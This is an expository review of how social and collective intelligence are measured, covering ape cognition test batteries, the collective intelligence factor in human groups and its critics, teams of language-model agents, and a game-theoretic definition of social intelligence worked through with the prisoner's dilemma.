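Herrmann and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. They argued that most of the criticisms apply equally to physical and social tasks, and so cannot explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The remaining criticism concerned the species of the experimenter. Where possible, they had chosen tasks on which earlier studies had found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. They had also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and within each species boldness did not correlate with social scores.

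This is a good answer to the suggestion that the apes were nervous or distracted, but it does not address their experience of human gestures, which would help on the social tasks and hardly at all on the physical ones. An ape can be at ease with a stranger and still not know what pointing means. The sanctuary apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the difference in experience, but nobody measured by how much.

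The reply also makes the social learning score weaker evidence of ability. Herrmann and colleagues wrote that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children more often copy the exact method. If so, the scores of 0.10 and 0.86 on this scale, which contributes most to the gap, partly reflect a preference for copying.

Some of the criticism is overstated. Leavens and colleagues write that the apes in all nine studies sat behind barriers and the children did not, but in the 2007 study the children sat behind a Plexiglas window. Haun (2016) identifies that study as the only comparison of social learning in children and other apes that used barriers for both, and notes that it lacked demonstrators of the apes' own species. Leavens and colleagues also argue that no behaviour can show that a mental state caused it, since nobody can observe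 the mental state independently. This argument would rule out nearly every psychological construct, in children as much as in apes. Their objections about rearing and testing do not depend on it.

Tomasello and Call (2008) reply to similar criticisms by Boesch in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, where they maintain that careful experiments can control for most such differences. They see no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, that they have more. They use this to defend testing captive apes, but they also concede that upbringing can change the scores. To separate the effects of upbringing and species, Leavens and colleagues suggest comparing apes of the same species with different early lives, or training apes for many months before testing them. Raising apes in human homes would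 be a more direct test, but many researchers now consider it unethical.

### Monkeys, bonobos and ravens

Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found that bonobos did better on tasks related to theory of mind, while chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes. The separate scales can therefore show differences between closely related apes that a single total score might hide.

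The results for more distant species are harder to explain. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find the monkeys' results largely comparable with those of the apes. Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for eight ravens, which chose with their beaks, and tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. One bird stopped taking part during the second round. Even at four months, the ravens performed much like adult apes on quantities, causality and all three social scales.

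Ravens, monkeys and apes may have similar social skills. But the social tasks might instead measure how well an animal responds to human signals, which all three could learn to about the same degree. The experimenters who tested the ravens had raised them by hand and trained them to interact with people, while those who tested the apes had no such history with them. Without a group of ravens raised differently, nobody can tell how much this helped the ravens. Pika and colleagues suspect that socialisation matters, and call for batteries less centred on human skills. They also caution that some task names overstate what the tasks measure, since following a gaze is at most a precursor of theory of mind.

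### Whether apes' scores are stable

The 2007 study tested each animal once, so it could not show whether an ape that did well would do well again. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities and predicted by developmental conditions* (Bohn, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) tested 43 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo on five tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. The only social task was a version of gaze following. The experimenter handed over pieces of food at a steady pace, then held one in front of her face and looked up at the ceiling for ten seconds. The ape scored if it looked up too.

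Four of the five tasks, including gaze following, measured individual differences well, with reliabilities of about 0.75 for half of a session's trials. The fifth, a choice between five and seven pieces of food, had a reliability of about 0.5. Bohn and colleagues separated lasting differences between apes from temporary ones, such as an ape being distracted that day. Lasting differences accounted for more than 75% of the variation that remained after removing measurement error. The apes looked up less often as the study went on, probably because nothing interesting appeared on the ceiling, but they largely kept their rank order.

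The best predictor of performance was the group an ape lived in. The two chimpanzee groups differed from each other, so species alone does not explain this. In the 2007 study, the orangutans all came from one centre and the chimpanzees from two sanctuaries, so some of the differences between these species may be differences between sites. Apes with more research experience also did better, and rearing history helped to predict gaze following. These findings support the view that an ape's past affects its score, although most of the variation came from differences between individuals that none of the recorded variables explained.

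Stable scores on individual tasks do not by themselves justify averaging across tasks. In the 2023 study, apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but gaze following, the only social task, was mostly unrelated to the rest. Bohn and colleagues therefore could not tell whether social skills correlate with one another. To find out, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave 48 apes six new tasks over ten sessions, again spread over a year and a half, and combined the results with earlier data from the same animals. The non-social tasks correlated substantially with one another, but the social tasks correlated neither with one another nor with the non-social tasks.

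The newer study, like the 2010 analysis, found no general social ability in apes. It also found no link between social and physical tasks, whereas the 2010 analysis found a factor that combined them in chimpanzees. The disagreement may come from the choice of tasks or from the small samples. Either way, an average of social tasks does not seem to measure a single ability in apes, even when each task gives consistent results. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, that researchers have no assessment tools built specifically for the different aspects of great ape cognition. Larger analyses may soon be possible with *EVApeCognition*, a public dataset that combines results from 150 publications on 81 apes, 78 of which took part in more than one study.

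## A common factor in the performance of groups

Groups of people that do well on one task tend to do well on others, whereas apes that did well on one social task did not reliably do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) named the ability behind the pattern in human groups collective intelligence, or c, and defined it as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers only the part of social intelligence that concerns how well people act together towards a shared goal, and it is scored for the group as a whole rather than for each member.

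### Two studies of 192 groups

In Study 1, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks that need different kinds of coordination: brainstorming, visual matrix puzzles, a moral problem, planning a shopping trip with limited resources, and typing a difficult text under time pressure. Each member also took an intelligence test alone. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer to test whether c predicted its performance. Study 2 had 152 groups of two to five people, a broader set of tasks, a different intelligence test, and an architectural design problem in place of checkers.

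The scores on the five tasks in Study 1 all correlated positively, and a factor analysis gave one main factor. Woolley and colleagues used the loadings on this factor to compute a c score for each group. The table shows how each task related to c, to the members' average intelligence and to the checkers result. Each value in the second column is the square of the value in the first.

| Group task | Correlation with c | Variance shared with c | Correlation with members' average intelligence | Correlation with checkers |
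|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Matrices | 0.86 | 74% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Moral problem | 0.42 | 18% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% | −0.06 | 0.39 |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The c score correlated with checkers at 0.52, more strongly than any single task did. But the margin over typing alone is small, and 40 groups are too few to show that it is real. In Study 2, c correlated with the design task at only 0.28 (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*), so it accounted for about 8% of the variance.

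### What a first factor of 43% means

The first factor accounted for just over 43% of the variance in Study 1 and 44% in Study 2. These figures are less impressive than they sound because they follow almost entirely from the number of tasks and the average correlation between them.

Suppose a battery has k tasks, each standardised to a variance of 1, so the total variance is k. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from group to group, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If every pair of tasks has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal, at 1/√k each. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each task adds 1 and each task's correlation with each of the others adds r. Multiplying this by the squared weight, 1/k, gives 1 + (k − 1)r. The component's share of the total variance is therefore

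share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The ten correlations between the five tasks in Study 1 average 0.28, so the formula gives the first component a share of (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%, of the variance. Five uncorrelated tasks would still give 20%, because a component can always match the variance of one task. With the same average correlation of 0.28, the share falls as tasks are added, from 64% with two tasks to 35% with ten. Woolley and colleagues note that 43% is typical of intelligence tests for individuals, where the first factor usually explains 30–50%, but this comparison is fair only between batteries with similar numbers of tasks. With ten tasks, a share of 43% would require an average correlation of about 0.37.

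In a small sample, unrelated tasks will correlate slightly by chance, and the analysis weights the tasks in the way that makes the first factor as large as possible. Woolley and colleagues allowed for this with parallel analysis, which estimates how large a factor chance alone would produce. The cut-off was 1.38 units of variance, or about 28% of the total for five tasks. The first factor was well above this, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlations. The second factor, at 18% in Study 1, was below the cut-off.

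A different extraction method, which counts only the variance that tasks share, reduced the first factor to 31% of the variance in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2. About two-thirds of the differences between groups on a typical task therefore came from something specific to that task or from error. Even a large first factor would not establish a common cause, because positive correlations always produce a general factor. A single-factor model fitted both sets of data well, but with 40 groups even a model that is quite wrong can fit well. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.28 between two tasks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.54.

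### Members' intelligence and social sensitivity

Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with members' intelligence, at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest score in the group. This finding attracted the most attention. c correlated at 0.26 with members' average score on the Eyes test, a theory-of-mind test that uses photographs of eyes, which Woolley and colleagues took as a measure of social sensitivity. It also correlated at 0.23 with the proportion of women, largely because women scored higher on the Eyes test. In the groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, c correlated at −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to do worse.

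The difference between the correlations for intelligence and social sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since there were fewer than 200 groups. Both correlations are also small: 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variance and 0.15 for about 2%.

Averaging may also partly explain the low correlations with intelligence. In Study 2, the intelligence of people who did the design task alone correlated with their results at 0.33, but the average intelligence of groups correlated with theirs at only 0.18. In randomly formed groups of three, average scores have a standard deviation only 58% as large as that of individual scores. If a point of intelligence helped a group as much as it helps a person working alone, and other influences varied just as much, the correlation would still fall from 0.33 to about 0.20. The drop is therefore not evidence that intelligence matters less when people work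 together.

It is also unclear what the Eyes test measures. Blanchard and colleagues point out that it depends partly on vocabulary, that most people score near the top, and that its items often correlate poorly with one another. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, the test predicts c equally well in groups that meet face to face and groups that work online. That would be odd if it measured only skill at reading faces. It may measure a broader theory of mind, or verbal ability, which helps in almost any group task.

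### The critics' case

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for c was insufficient. They argued that the general factor explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. Two tasks in Study 1 support their argument: brainstorming and the moral problem shared only 14% and 18% of their variance with c. Even these figures are inflated, because each task is part of the c score.

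They also suggested that something other than a group ability had inflated the correlations. One possibility is low effort. Suppose that five tasks are unrelated, but one group in ten does not try and scores two standard deviations lower on all of them. This alone would produce correlations of about 0.26, close to the observed average. In Study 1, four such groups would be enough. The nested structure of the data could also have inflated the correlations, because the same members produce all of a group's scores and one able person can raise them all.

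Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the weaker correlations, and that the data did not support their account of effort and ability as statistical artefacts. Part of this dispute is about what c is supposed to be. A manager who wants to predict which team will do well next month can use a score that reflects effort, as long as the teams that make little effort now continue to do so. But for someone who claims that groups have an ability of their own, the effort and talent of individual members are rival explanations.

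Bates and Gupta (2017) pressed this second point in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences in group intelligence. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women predicted how well groups did. This result is very different from a correlation of 0.15, perhaps partly because the tasks were different. In Woolley and colleagues' Study 1, members' intelligence was unrelated to how well groups planned a shopping trip, which is not a standard intelligence test. But even on matrices, which are a standard test, the correlation with the group's score was only 0.19. Bates and Gupta's estimate is also imprecise, because 312 people in groups of three make only 104 groups, spread over three studies.

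In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) chose tasks modelled on individual intelligence tests, including vocabulary, matrices and memory for a short film. Two factors fitted their data better than one, and neither was related to turn-taking or the Eyes test. The study had only 29 groups, so it is weak evidence about the number of factors and could easily have missed a real effect of turn-taking.

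### The defenders' larger sample

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence for c. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro, correlations between tasks averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, and the general factor explained an average of 44% of the variance. The sample is too large for chance to explain the correlations.

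The meta-analysis does much less to answer the other objections. Its average correlation of 0.27 is no higher than the one Crede and Howardson found unconvincing, and groups that make no effort could be present in 22 studies as easily as in one. All the studies came from the same research team and used its own battery of tasks, and one of the researchers told the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, that they all ran on one online platform. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that the meta-analysis left out published studies that used other tests, and that most of those studies disagree with its findings. Repeating one battery many times cannot show whether a different set of tasks would reveal the same factor.

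Other batteries have given mixed results. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro, a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, and several factors for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. Barlow and Dennis found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and outcome tasks, half the figure from Study 1. More than half of those groups came from studies that did not control for members' intelligence.

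In Riedl and colleagues' own results, members' skill also mattered more than it did in the 2010 paper. The best predictor of c was the way groups collaborated, followed by individual skill and then group composition. Blanchard and colleagues, who studied pairs working on well-structured tasks, likewise give most weight to cognitive ability and confidence, with only "a pinch of social sensitivity". Whether intelligence or social skill matters more probably depends on the group's task.

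The defenders of the single factor have since revised it. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) used data from the same number of studies, people and groups as the 2021 meta-analysis, and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. There is good evidence that c is an index that modestly predicts performance, but not that it is one ability separate from the abilities of the members.

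### Groups of artificial agents

*Factors of Collective Intelligence* (Chmait, Dowe and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to measure collective intelligence in software. Its "factors" are influences on performance, such as the number of agents and the time available, and the study included no factor analysis. The agents moved around a grid, gaining reward near a Good object and losing it near an Evil one. A group's score was the mean reward per agent per step, between −1 and 1.

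The simplest agents moved to whichever neighbouring cell offered the most reward. Chmait and colleagues tested them alone and in groups of ten under four rules:

- Indirect signals: agents leave fake rewards that guide their neighbours.
- Pooled observations: every agent knows what all the others see.
- Auctioned leadership: the agent that sees the highest reward chooses where everyone goes.
- Imitation: agents follow an unscored "oracle", which knows where the Good object will go next, whenever it is in view.

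| | Grid of about 100 cells | Grid of about 900 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Indirect signals | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Pooled observations | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Auctioned leadership | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Imitation | 0.57 | 0.07 |

All the groups beat the lone agent, but their ranking changed with the size of the grid. Imitation was best on the small grid, where the oracle was often in view, and pooling was best by far on the large one. The rank correlation between the two columns for the four groups is −0.6. Four groups are far too few for a factor analysis, but the change in ranking shows that a group's advantage can depend on the environment even when its members stay the same.

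More recently, researchers extracted a common factor from the performance of 108 teams of language-model agents, which differed in size, the models they used and who could communicate with whom. The factor helped predict how well teams would do on new tasks. This is the closest parallel to the 2010 studies so far, but the factor's meaning depends heavily on which teams the researchers built. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single dimension explains 75% of the variance in 156 individual models' scores on ten benchmarks. Teams of strong models will therefore tend to beat teams of weak ones on every task, so a sample that includes both will produce a general factor even if teamwork adds nothing. A better test would hold the models constant and vary only how they work together.

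Experiments that vary both the model and the way a team is organised suggest that each matters. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared teams built from eight language models on 25 tasks in a simulation called CREW-Wildfire. The choice of model significantly affected performance, but medium-sized models did better than large ones under the organising method tested. That method improved performance by broadly similar proportions whichever model the team used. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compared 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. As its title suggests, these benefits have a limit, and a sufficiently strong agent may do better without a team.

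A team's score also depends on how the members' answers are combined. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. But if the copies vote, adding more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found both patterns in language models, and a formula that treats the copies as independent predicted the voting results to within half a percentage point. In such cases the team has no ability of its own, since its score follows from how one member answers and how the answers are combined.

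When members interact, their separate answers are not enough to assess the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction could magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn a model's preferences, and that these effects did not grow in proportion to group size. A group can also fail to use what a member knows. Research on human teams distinguishes weak synergy, in which a group beats its average member, from strong synergy, in which it at least matches its best one. People usually achieve strong synergy when they know who the expert is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) applied this distinction to language models, using classic group exercises such as surviving on the moon, and found that the teams held back their expert members. A team could therefore have a high c and still do worse than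 its best member would alone.

Some of this work relies on the human studies more than the evidence allows. *Superminds Test* (2026), which proposes structured tasks for testing whole societies of agents, treats it as established that c depends more on social sensitivity and interaction than on individual ability. Researchers still dispute this for people, and some of the predictors may not apply to machines at all. If a program gives every agent the same number of turns, for example, turn-taking cannot explain why one team beats another.

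### Why a group score cannot be divided among its members

Suppose three people each know one digit of a code, and their group scores 100 for opening a lock. If any one of them were missing, the score would be 0, so each seems to have contributed all 100 points. In another group that also scores 100, all three people know the whole code. Any of them could leave without affecting the score, so each seems to have contributed nothing. An equal split would credit every member of both groups with about 33 points, even though only the first group needed all three people.

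The Shapley value, a more careful rule from game theory, averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could have assembled. The shares always add up to the total, but in both of these groups they again come to 33 each. The rule also requires a score for every possible subgroup, so a group of five needs 31 scores.

Recording each member's results separately does not solve the problem either. Chmait and colleagues arranged agents running the same program in a hierarchy, in which each agent received information from those below it. The agents at the top scored far above the group's average because of their position. Conversely, a person who draws out quieter colleagues may improve a group's answers without producing any of them. To detect that skill, researchers would have to move the person through many groups and check whether each group did better with that person than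 with somebody else in the same place.

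## Defining social intelligence as expected reward among other agents

The definition of social intelligence that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2014 is also based on trying one individual in many groups. An agent plays many games with many partners and opponents, and its social intelligence is the average reward it can expect.

They wanted to replace tasks that don't follow from any definition of social intelligence, such as recognising oneself in a mirror. An animal that passes the mirror test may still fare badly among others. Testers could instead put a person among others and see how that person gets on, though they rarely do. This approach follows from definitions like Thorndike's, but the tester has to choose the other people and their roles. The same problem arises with animals. Lions are good at predicting how zebras move, but may be worse at predicting other prey.

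### From universal intelligence tests to social ones

The definition grew out of attempts to measure the intelligence of any system. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argued that methods that work for people of different ages fail for systems with very different senses, speeds and surroundings. They defined intelligence as an agent's weighted average reward over all the environments a computer can run. An environment is a game or world in which agents observe, act and receive rewards. Each environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

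Nobody can calculate this average, because it has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding the shortest program. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presents a finite test that adapts to the agent. The first environments are simple and allow very little time. Each new environment allows 50% more time than the last, and its difficulty goes up or down with the agent's rewards.

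In trials of a prototype test, people usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*). The paper suggests that the test may have missed social intelligence because its environments rarely contained anything that could properly be called another agent. The weights make such agents extremely rare. If a capable opponent needs a program of 1,000 bits, adding it to a simple game divides the game's weight by about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the result has almost no effect on the average. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) wrote in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that using such weights might be like defining intelligence for agents on Mars.

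Testers can add other agents deliberately, but then they have to decide which ones. A game against a clever opponent is harder than the same game against a stupid one, so they need to know the opponents' intelligence before they can interpret anyone's score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to escape this circle with the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It assigns a probability to every combination of an environment and a set of agents, as follows:

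1. Draw an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely.
2. Draw the agents at random in the same way.
3. Let the agents act, and keep track of each one's average reward, R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. After each step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants, and put a new agent in its place.
5. With a small fixed probability, also replace the environment but keep the agents.

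With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the highest possible average has a 1% chance of removal at each step, and one with the lowest has an 11% chance. The distribution "of degree i" gives the probabilities after i steps. At higher degrees, agents that do well among others become more common. The agents do not reproduce or mutate, and all have the same "body", so only their behaviour affects their survival. Replacing the environment from time to time favours agents that can adapt over those specialised in one game.

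This distribution is impossible to compute for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's average. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggested approximating it by testing a set of agents together, keeping the best, and testing those alongside new agents in the next round. They acknowledged that a highly intelligent agent might lose to a less intelligent one in an early round, but expected it to rank where it should if testers reintroduced it later.

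### What happened when learning programs had company

The 2012 experiments were a first step towards such a test. The agents moved between nine connected cells, where Good objects left positive rewards and Evil objects left negative ones, as in the later study by Chmait and colleagues. Uncollected rewards halved at every step. Three of the six agents used the standard learning methods Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which each keep a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The other three were an "oracle" that had access to Good's next move, a follower that moved to Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and an agent that moved at random.

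Tested alone for 10,000 steps, the follower averaged a reward of slightly more than 0.5 and the random agent averaged 0. The three learners improved slowly and were approaching the follower's average by the end. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then let the agents compete, and any agents in the same cell split its reward.

| Learners' competitors | Steps | Learners' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's 0.5 |
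| Each other, the oracle, the follower and the random agent | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent |
| Each other and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Each other only | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for two, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

The learners did badly even when their only competitors were one another and an agent with no intelligence, probably because their tables were so large. If a learner can see all nine cells, each additional agent multiplies the number of possible situations by up to nine, so five additional agents multiply it by up to 59,049. The learner then rarely encounters the same situation twice.

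The final scores do not show how much of the apparent partial recovery in the last row came from removing the random agent and how much from making the run ten times as long. The three learners also had to share the available rewards. Together they collected about 0.5, roughly what the follower gets alone, so sharing could account for most of their shortfall by the end of the run.

In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards. With the random agent present, the learners did even worse than in competition, probably because each one's reward now depended on what all the others did, making it harder to tell which of its own actions had helped. Without the random agent, and again with 100,000 steps, SARSA in particular did better than it had in competition. In a final experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents competed against a team of two SARSA agents.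 The teams did about equally well, but within each team one agent averaged about 0.13 and the other close to 0. Some of this gap is an artefact of the analysis, which put the better performer of each pair first.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that testers might be able to measure social intelligence using partners less intelligent than the agent being tested. But the randomly moving agents in their experiments had no beliefs, plans or habits to understand, so a learner that failed alongside them showed that it stored experience poorly, and its low score is weak evidence about its social ability. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would do much better than the learners in these environments, but did not test any people.

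### Building the definition

The 2014 definition still averages over environments, but it also explicitly specifies the other agents. Each environment has one place per agent, so noughts and crosses has two places and five-a-side football has ten. At every step, each agent receives an observation, acts, and then receives a reward that may depend on what all the agents do.

Places can be grouped into teams, and two places are in the same team if and only if they receive the same reward at every step. The environment fixes the teams, whereas agents can form and break alliances as they play, and allies need not receive the same rewards. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do not divide a team's reward according to each member's contribution, so a weak player in a winning team gets as much as the best player. Their scores can still differ under the definition, because each would also play in many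 other line-ups, and any agent that takes a given place plays with the same other agents.

A line-up is the list of agents that fill the places, including the agent under test. To score an agent, a tester leaves one place open, fills the others, and puts the agent in the open place. The agent's social intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ w_M(μ) × w_S(i, μ) × w_L(l) × R_i(μ[l ← π])

where the sum runs over every environment, every place in it and every way of filling the other places. The symbols mean:

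- π is the agent under test, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and w_M(μ) is its weight.
- i is the place the agent takes, and w_S(i, μ) is the weight of that place.
- l is a line-up with place i left open, and w_L(l) is its weight.
- μ[l ← π] is the environment with that line-up, once the agent has taken the open place.
- R_i is the average reward per step that the agent in place i can expect over an endless game.

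If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each set of weights adds up to 1, the score also lies between −1 and 1. It is the agent's expected reward if someone picked the environment, the agent's place in it and the other agents at random, with the weights as probabilities.

The weight of a line-up can be the product of the weights of the agents in it. If two partners have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the line-up containing both has a weight of 0.1. This is convenient, but old teammates are then no more likely to appear together than strangers. A tester who wants to measure how well someone joins an established team would need to set the line-up weights directly.

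Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish competitive social intelligence, the ability to do well when others want the same rewards, from cooperative social intelligence, the ability to do well when others share the rewards. The sum combines both. Very able agents usually make an environment easier as teammates and harder as opponents, so the same agents can raise one part of the score and lower the other.

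### A worked example with the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or blame the other. If both cooperate, each serves two years. If both blame, each serves three. If only one blames, that suspect serves one year and the other serves four. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the sentences so that one year becomes a reward of 1 and four years a reward of −1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1/3, and mutual blame gives each −1/3. The game repeats indefinitely, and each player sees the other's previous move.

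Suppose this is the only environment, so its weight is 1. The two places are identical, so the place weights make no difference. The population of partners contains three types:

- Cooperators always cooperate. Their total weight is c.
- Blamers always blame. Their total weight is b.
- Tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Their total weight is t.

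The weights add up to 1. The long-run average rewards are:

| Agent under test | With a cooperator | With a blamer | With a tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Always blames | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

An agent that always blames gets 1 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and −1/3 in every later round. Over an endless game, the first round has no effect on the average, so the table shows −1/3. The scores are the weighted sums of the rows:

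Always blaming: c × 1 + b × (−1/3) + t × (−1/3) = c − b/3 − t/3

Tit-for-tat: c × 1/3 + b × (−1/3) + t × 1/3 = c/3 − b/3 + t/3

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(c − t)/3, so always blaming outscores tit-for-tat exactly when cooperators have more weight than tit-for-tat players. The weight of the blamers doesn't affect the comparison, because both agents get −1/3 from them.

The next table gives the scores for two populations. One of the agents adapts to its partner. It cooperates in the first round and blames in the second to see how the partner responds. From then on, it blames cooperators and blamers, and cooperates with tit-for-tat players. The two opening rounds don't lower its long-run score, and no strategy can do better against these three types of partner.

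| Agent under test | 60% cooperators, 20% blamers, 20% tit-for-tat | 20% cooperators, 20% blamers, 60% tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to its partner | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Always blames | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always cooperates | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Always blaming drops from second place to last, although the agent behaves the same way in both populations. In the first population, it gets most of the adaptive agent's reward while ignoring its partner. If there were no tit-for-tat players, it would match the adaptive agent, and understanding other players would bring no extra reward. A high score is evidence of social understanding only if understanding the other agents increases reward. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore list properties that an environment and its population should have before anyone uses them as a test.

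How the agents are grouped into teams matters as much as which agents are present. Suppose the two suspects form one team and each receives the average of their two rewards. Mutual cooperation still gives each 1/3 and mutual blame −1/3, but if only one blames, both now get 0. Cooperating always raises the team's reward, so the agent that always cooperates does at least as well as the others in every population, and the agent that always blames never does better than tit-for-tat.

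### How a finite test samples from the sum

The full sum usually has far too many terms to calculate. In a five-player game with ten possible partners, a single environment allows 10,000 ways to fill the other four places, or 50,000 if the agent takes each place in turn. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore define a test as a sample of episodes. For each episode, the tester picks an environment, a place for the agent, a line-up and a number of steps, and records the agent's average reward. The test score is a weighted average of these rewards.

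They distinguish the weight of an episode, which is its importance in the definition, from the probability that the tester picks it. A tester might often pick an episode of low weight because it is very informative, or choose a varied sample to avoid learning the same thing twice. They also allow the weight and the probability to be equal, so that the test approaches the true score quickly.

This last suggestion can give the wrong test score, because their formula multiplies each reward by its weight. If a tester draws episodes independently, with probabilities equal to their weights, and then applies the weights again, the most important episodes have too much influence on the score. In the first population above, always blaming would score about 0.76, however large the sample, although its true score is 0.47. To avoid this, the tester can take a plain average of the sampled rewards or divide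 each weight by the probability of picking that episode.

Episode length also affects the scores. If each game lasts only ten rounds, an agent that always blames averages −0.2 against a tit-for-tat player, because the first-round reward of 1 counts for a tenth of the result. Tit-for-tat averages −0.4 against a blamer, since it gets −1 in the first round. With 35% cooperators, 20% blamers and 45% tit-for-tat players, always blaming then scores 0.193 and tit-for-tat 0.187, compared with 0.13 and 0.20 in the endless game. A short test can therefore reverse the definition's ranking, even if it includes every type of partner in the right proportions. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave open whether all rewards should count equally, as they do here, or whether later ones should count for more because an agent needs time to learn how to behave.

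### Whether the definition solves the original problem

The definition does close the gap between what researchers mean by social intelligence and what they test. Each episode of the game is a direct sample of how well an agent does among others, so researchers don't have to argue that it is a sign of this, as they would for mirror recognition. In the terms used earlier, the score is explicitly an index, with the environments and partners as its basket of goods.

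But testers still have to choose what to include, and they now have to weight games and partners instead of traits. The definition doesn't imply using the prisoner's dilemma or a population with 60% cooperators, just as Thorndike's definition doesn't imply a test of faces. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call the formula a skeleton and acknowledge that its validity depends on the choice of agents and environments. The formula even accepts environments for a single agent, such as a maze. If testers included only mazes, it would measure how well the agent deals with mazes.

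Making the weights explicit is still an advance. Two researchers who disagree about a score can find the game or partner responsible, change its weight and recalculate, as in the two populations above. Reweighting a score based on traits would not settle whether those traits are related to getting on with people.

An agent has a social intelligence score only relative to a population, so any claim about how socially intelligent a program is must specify that population. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) similarly argues that intelligence in general, as the ability to perform tasks successfully, belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include other agents, because performance will generally change if the context does. An employer therefore cannot tell from a program's score among other programs how well it will do among people.

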